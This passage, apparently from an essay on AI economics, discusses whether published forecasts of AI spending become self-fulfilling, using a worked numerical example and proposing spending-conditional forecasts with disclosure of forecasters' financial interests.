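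There is no direct evidence that a published forecast has led to investment that would not otherwise have happened. The best-known misses suggest that the effect is limited. Carey, Lohn and Musser did not dissuade investors from funding the boom, and the $25 trillion that GATE projected did not materialize. Researchers could look for market movements around the publication of major forecasts, as Andrews and Farboodi did for model releases. But forecasts often appear alongside new models or funding rounds, which would make the forecasts' effect hard to isolate.

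Even a modest effect on spending would make forecasts look better than they are. Suppose spending would grow 40% a year if nobody published a forecast, and every ten points of predicted growth add two points to actual growth. A forecast of 50% would then be exactly right, but the forecast itself would have caused ten of those 50 points. Its accuracy would be weak evidence that the spending was justified. Pessimistic forecasts can also help cause what they predict, particularly for companies that have to refinance their debts.

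Forecasts with a separate branch for each level of spending are less exposed to this problem. Investors' reactions don't affect whether a forecast is right about how much AI would improve at a given level of spending, just as, in Merton's example, predictions about Halley's comet don't affect its orbit. Publication can change the probability of each branch, so forecasters who hold shares in AI companies, or who work for one, should disclose that interest next to the probabilities.
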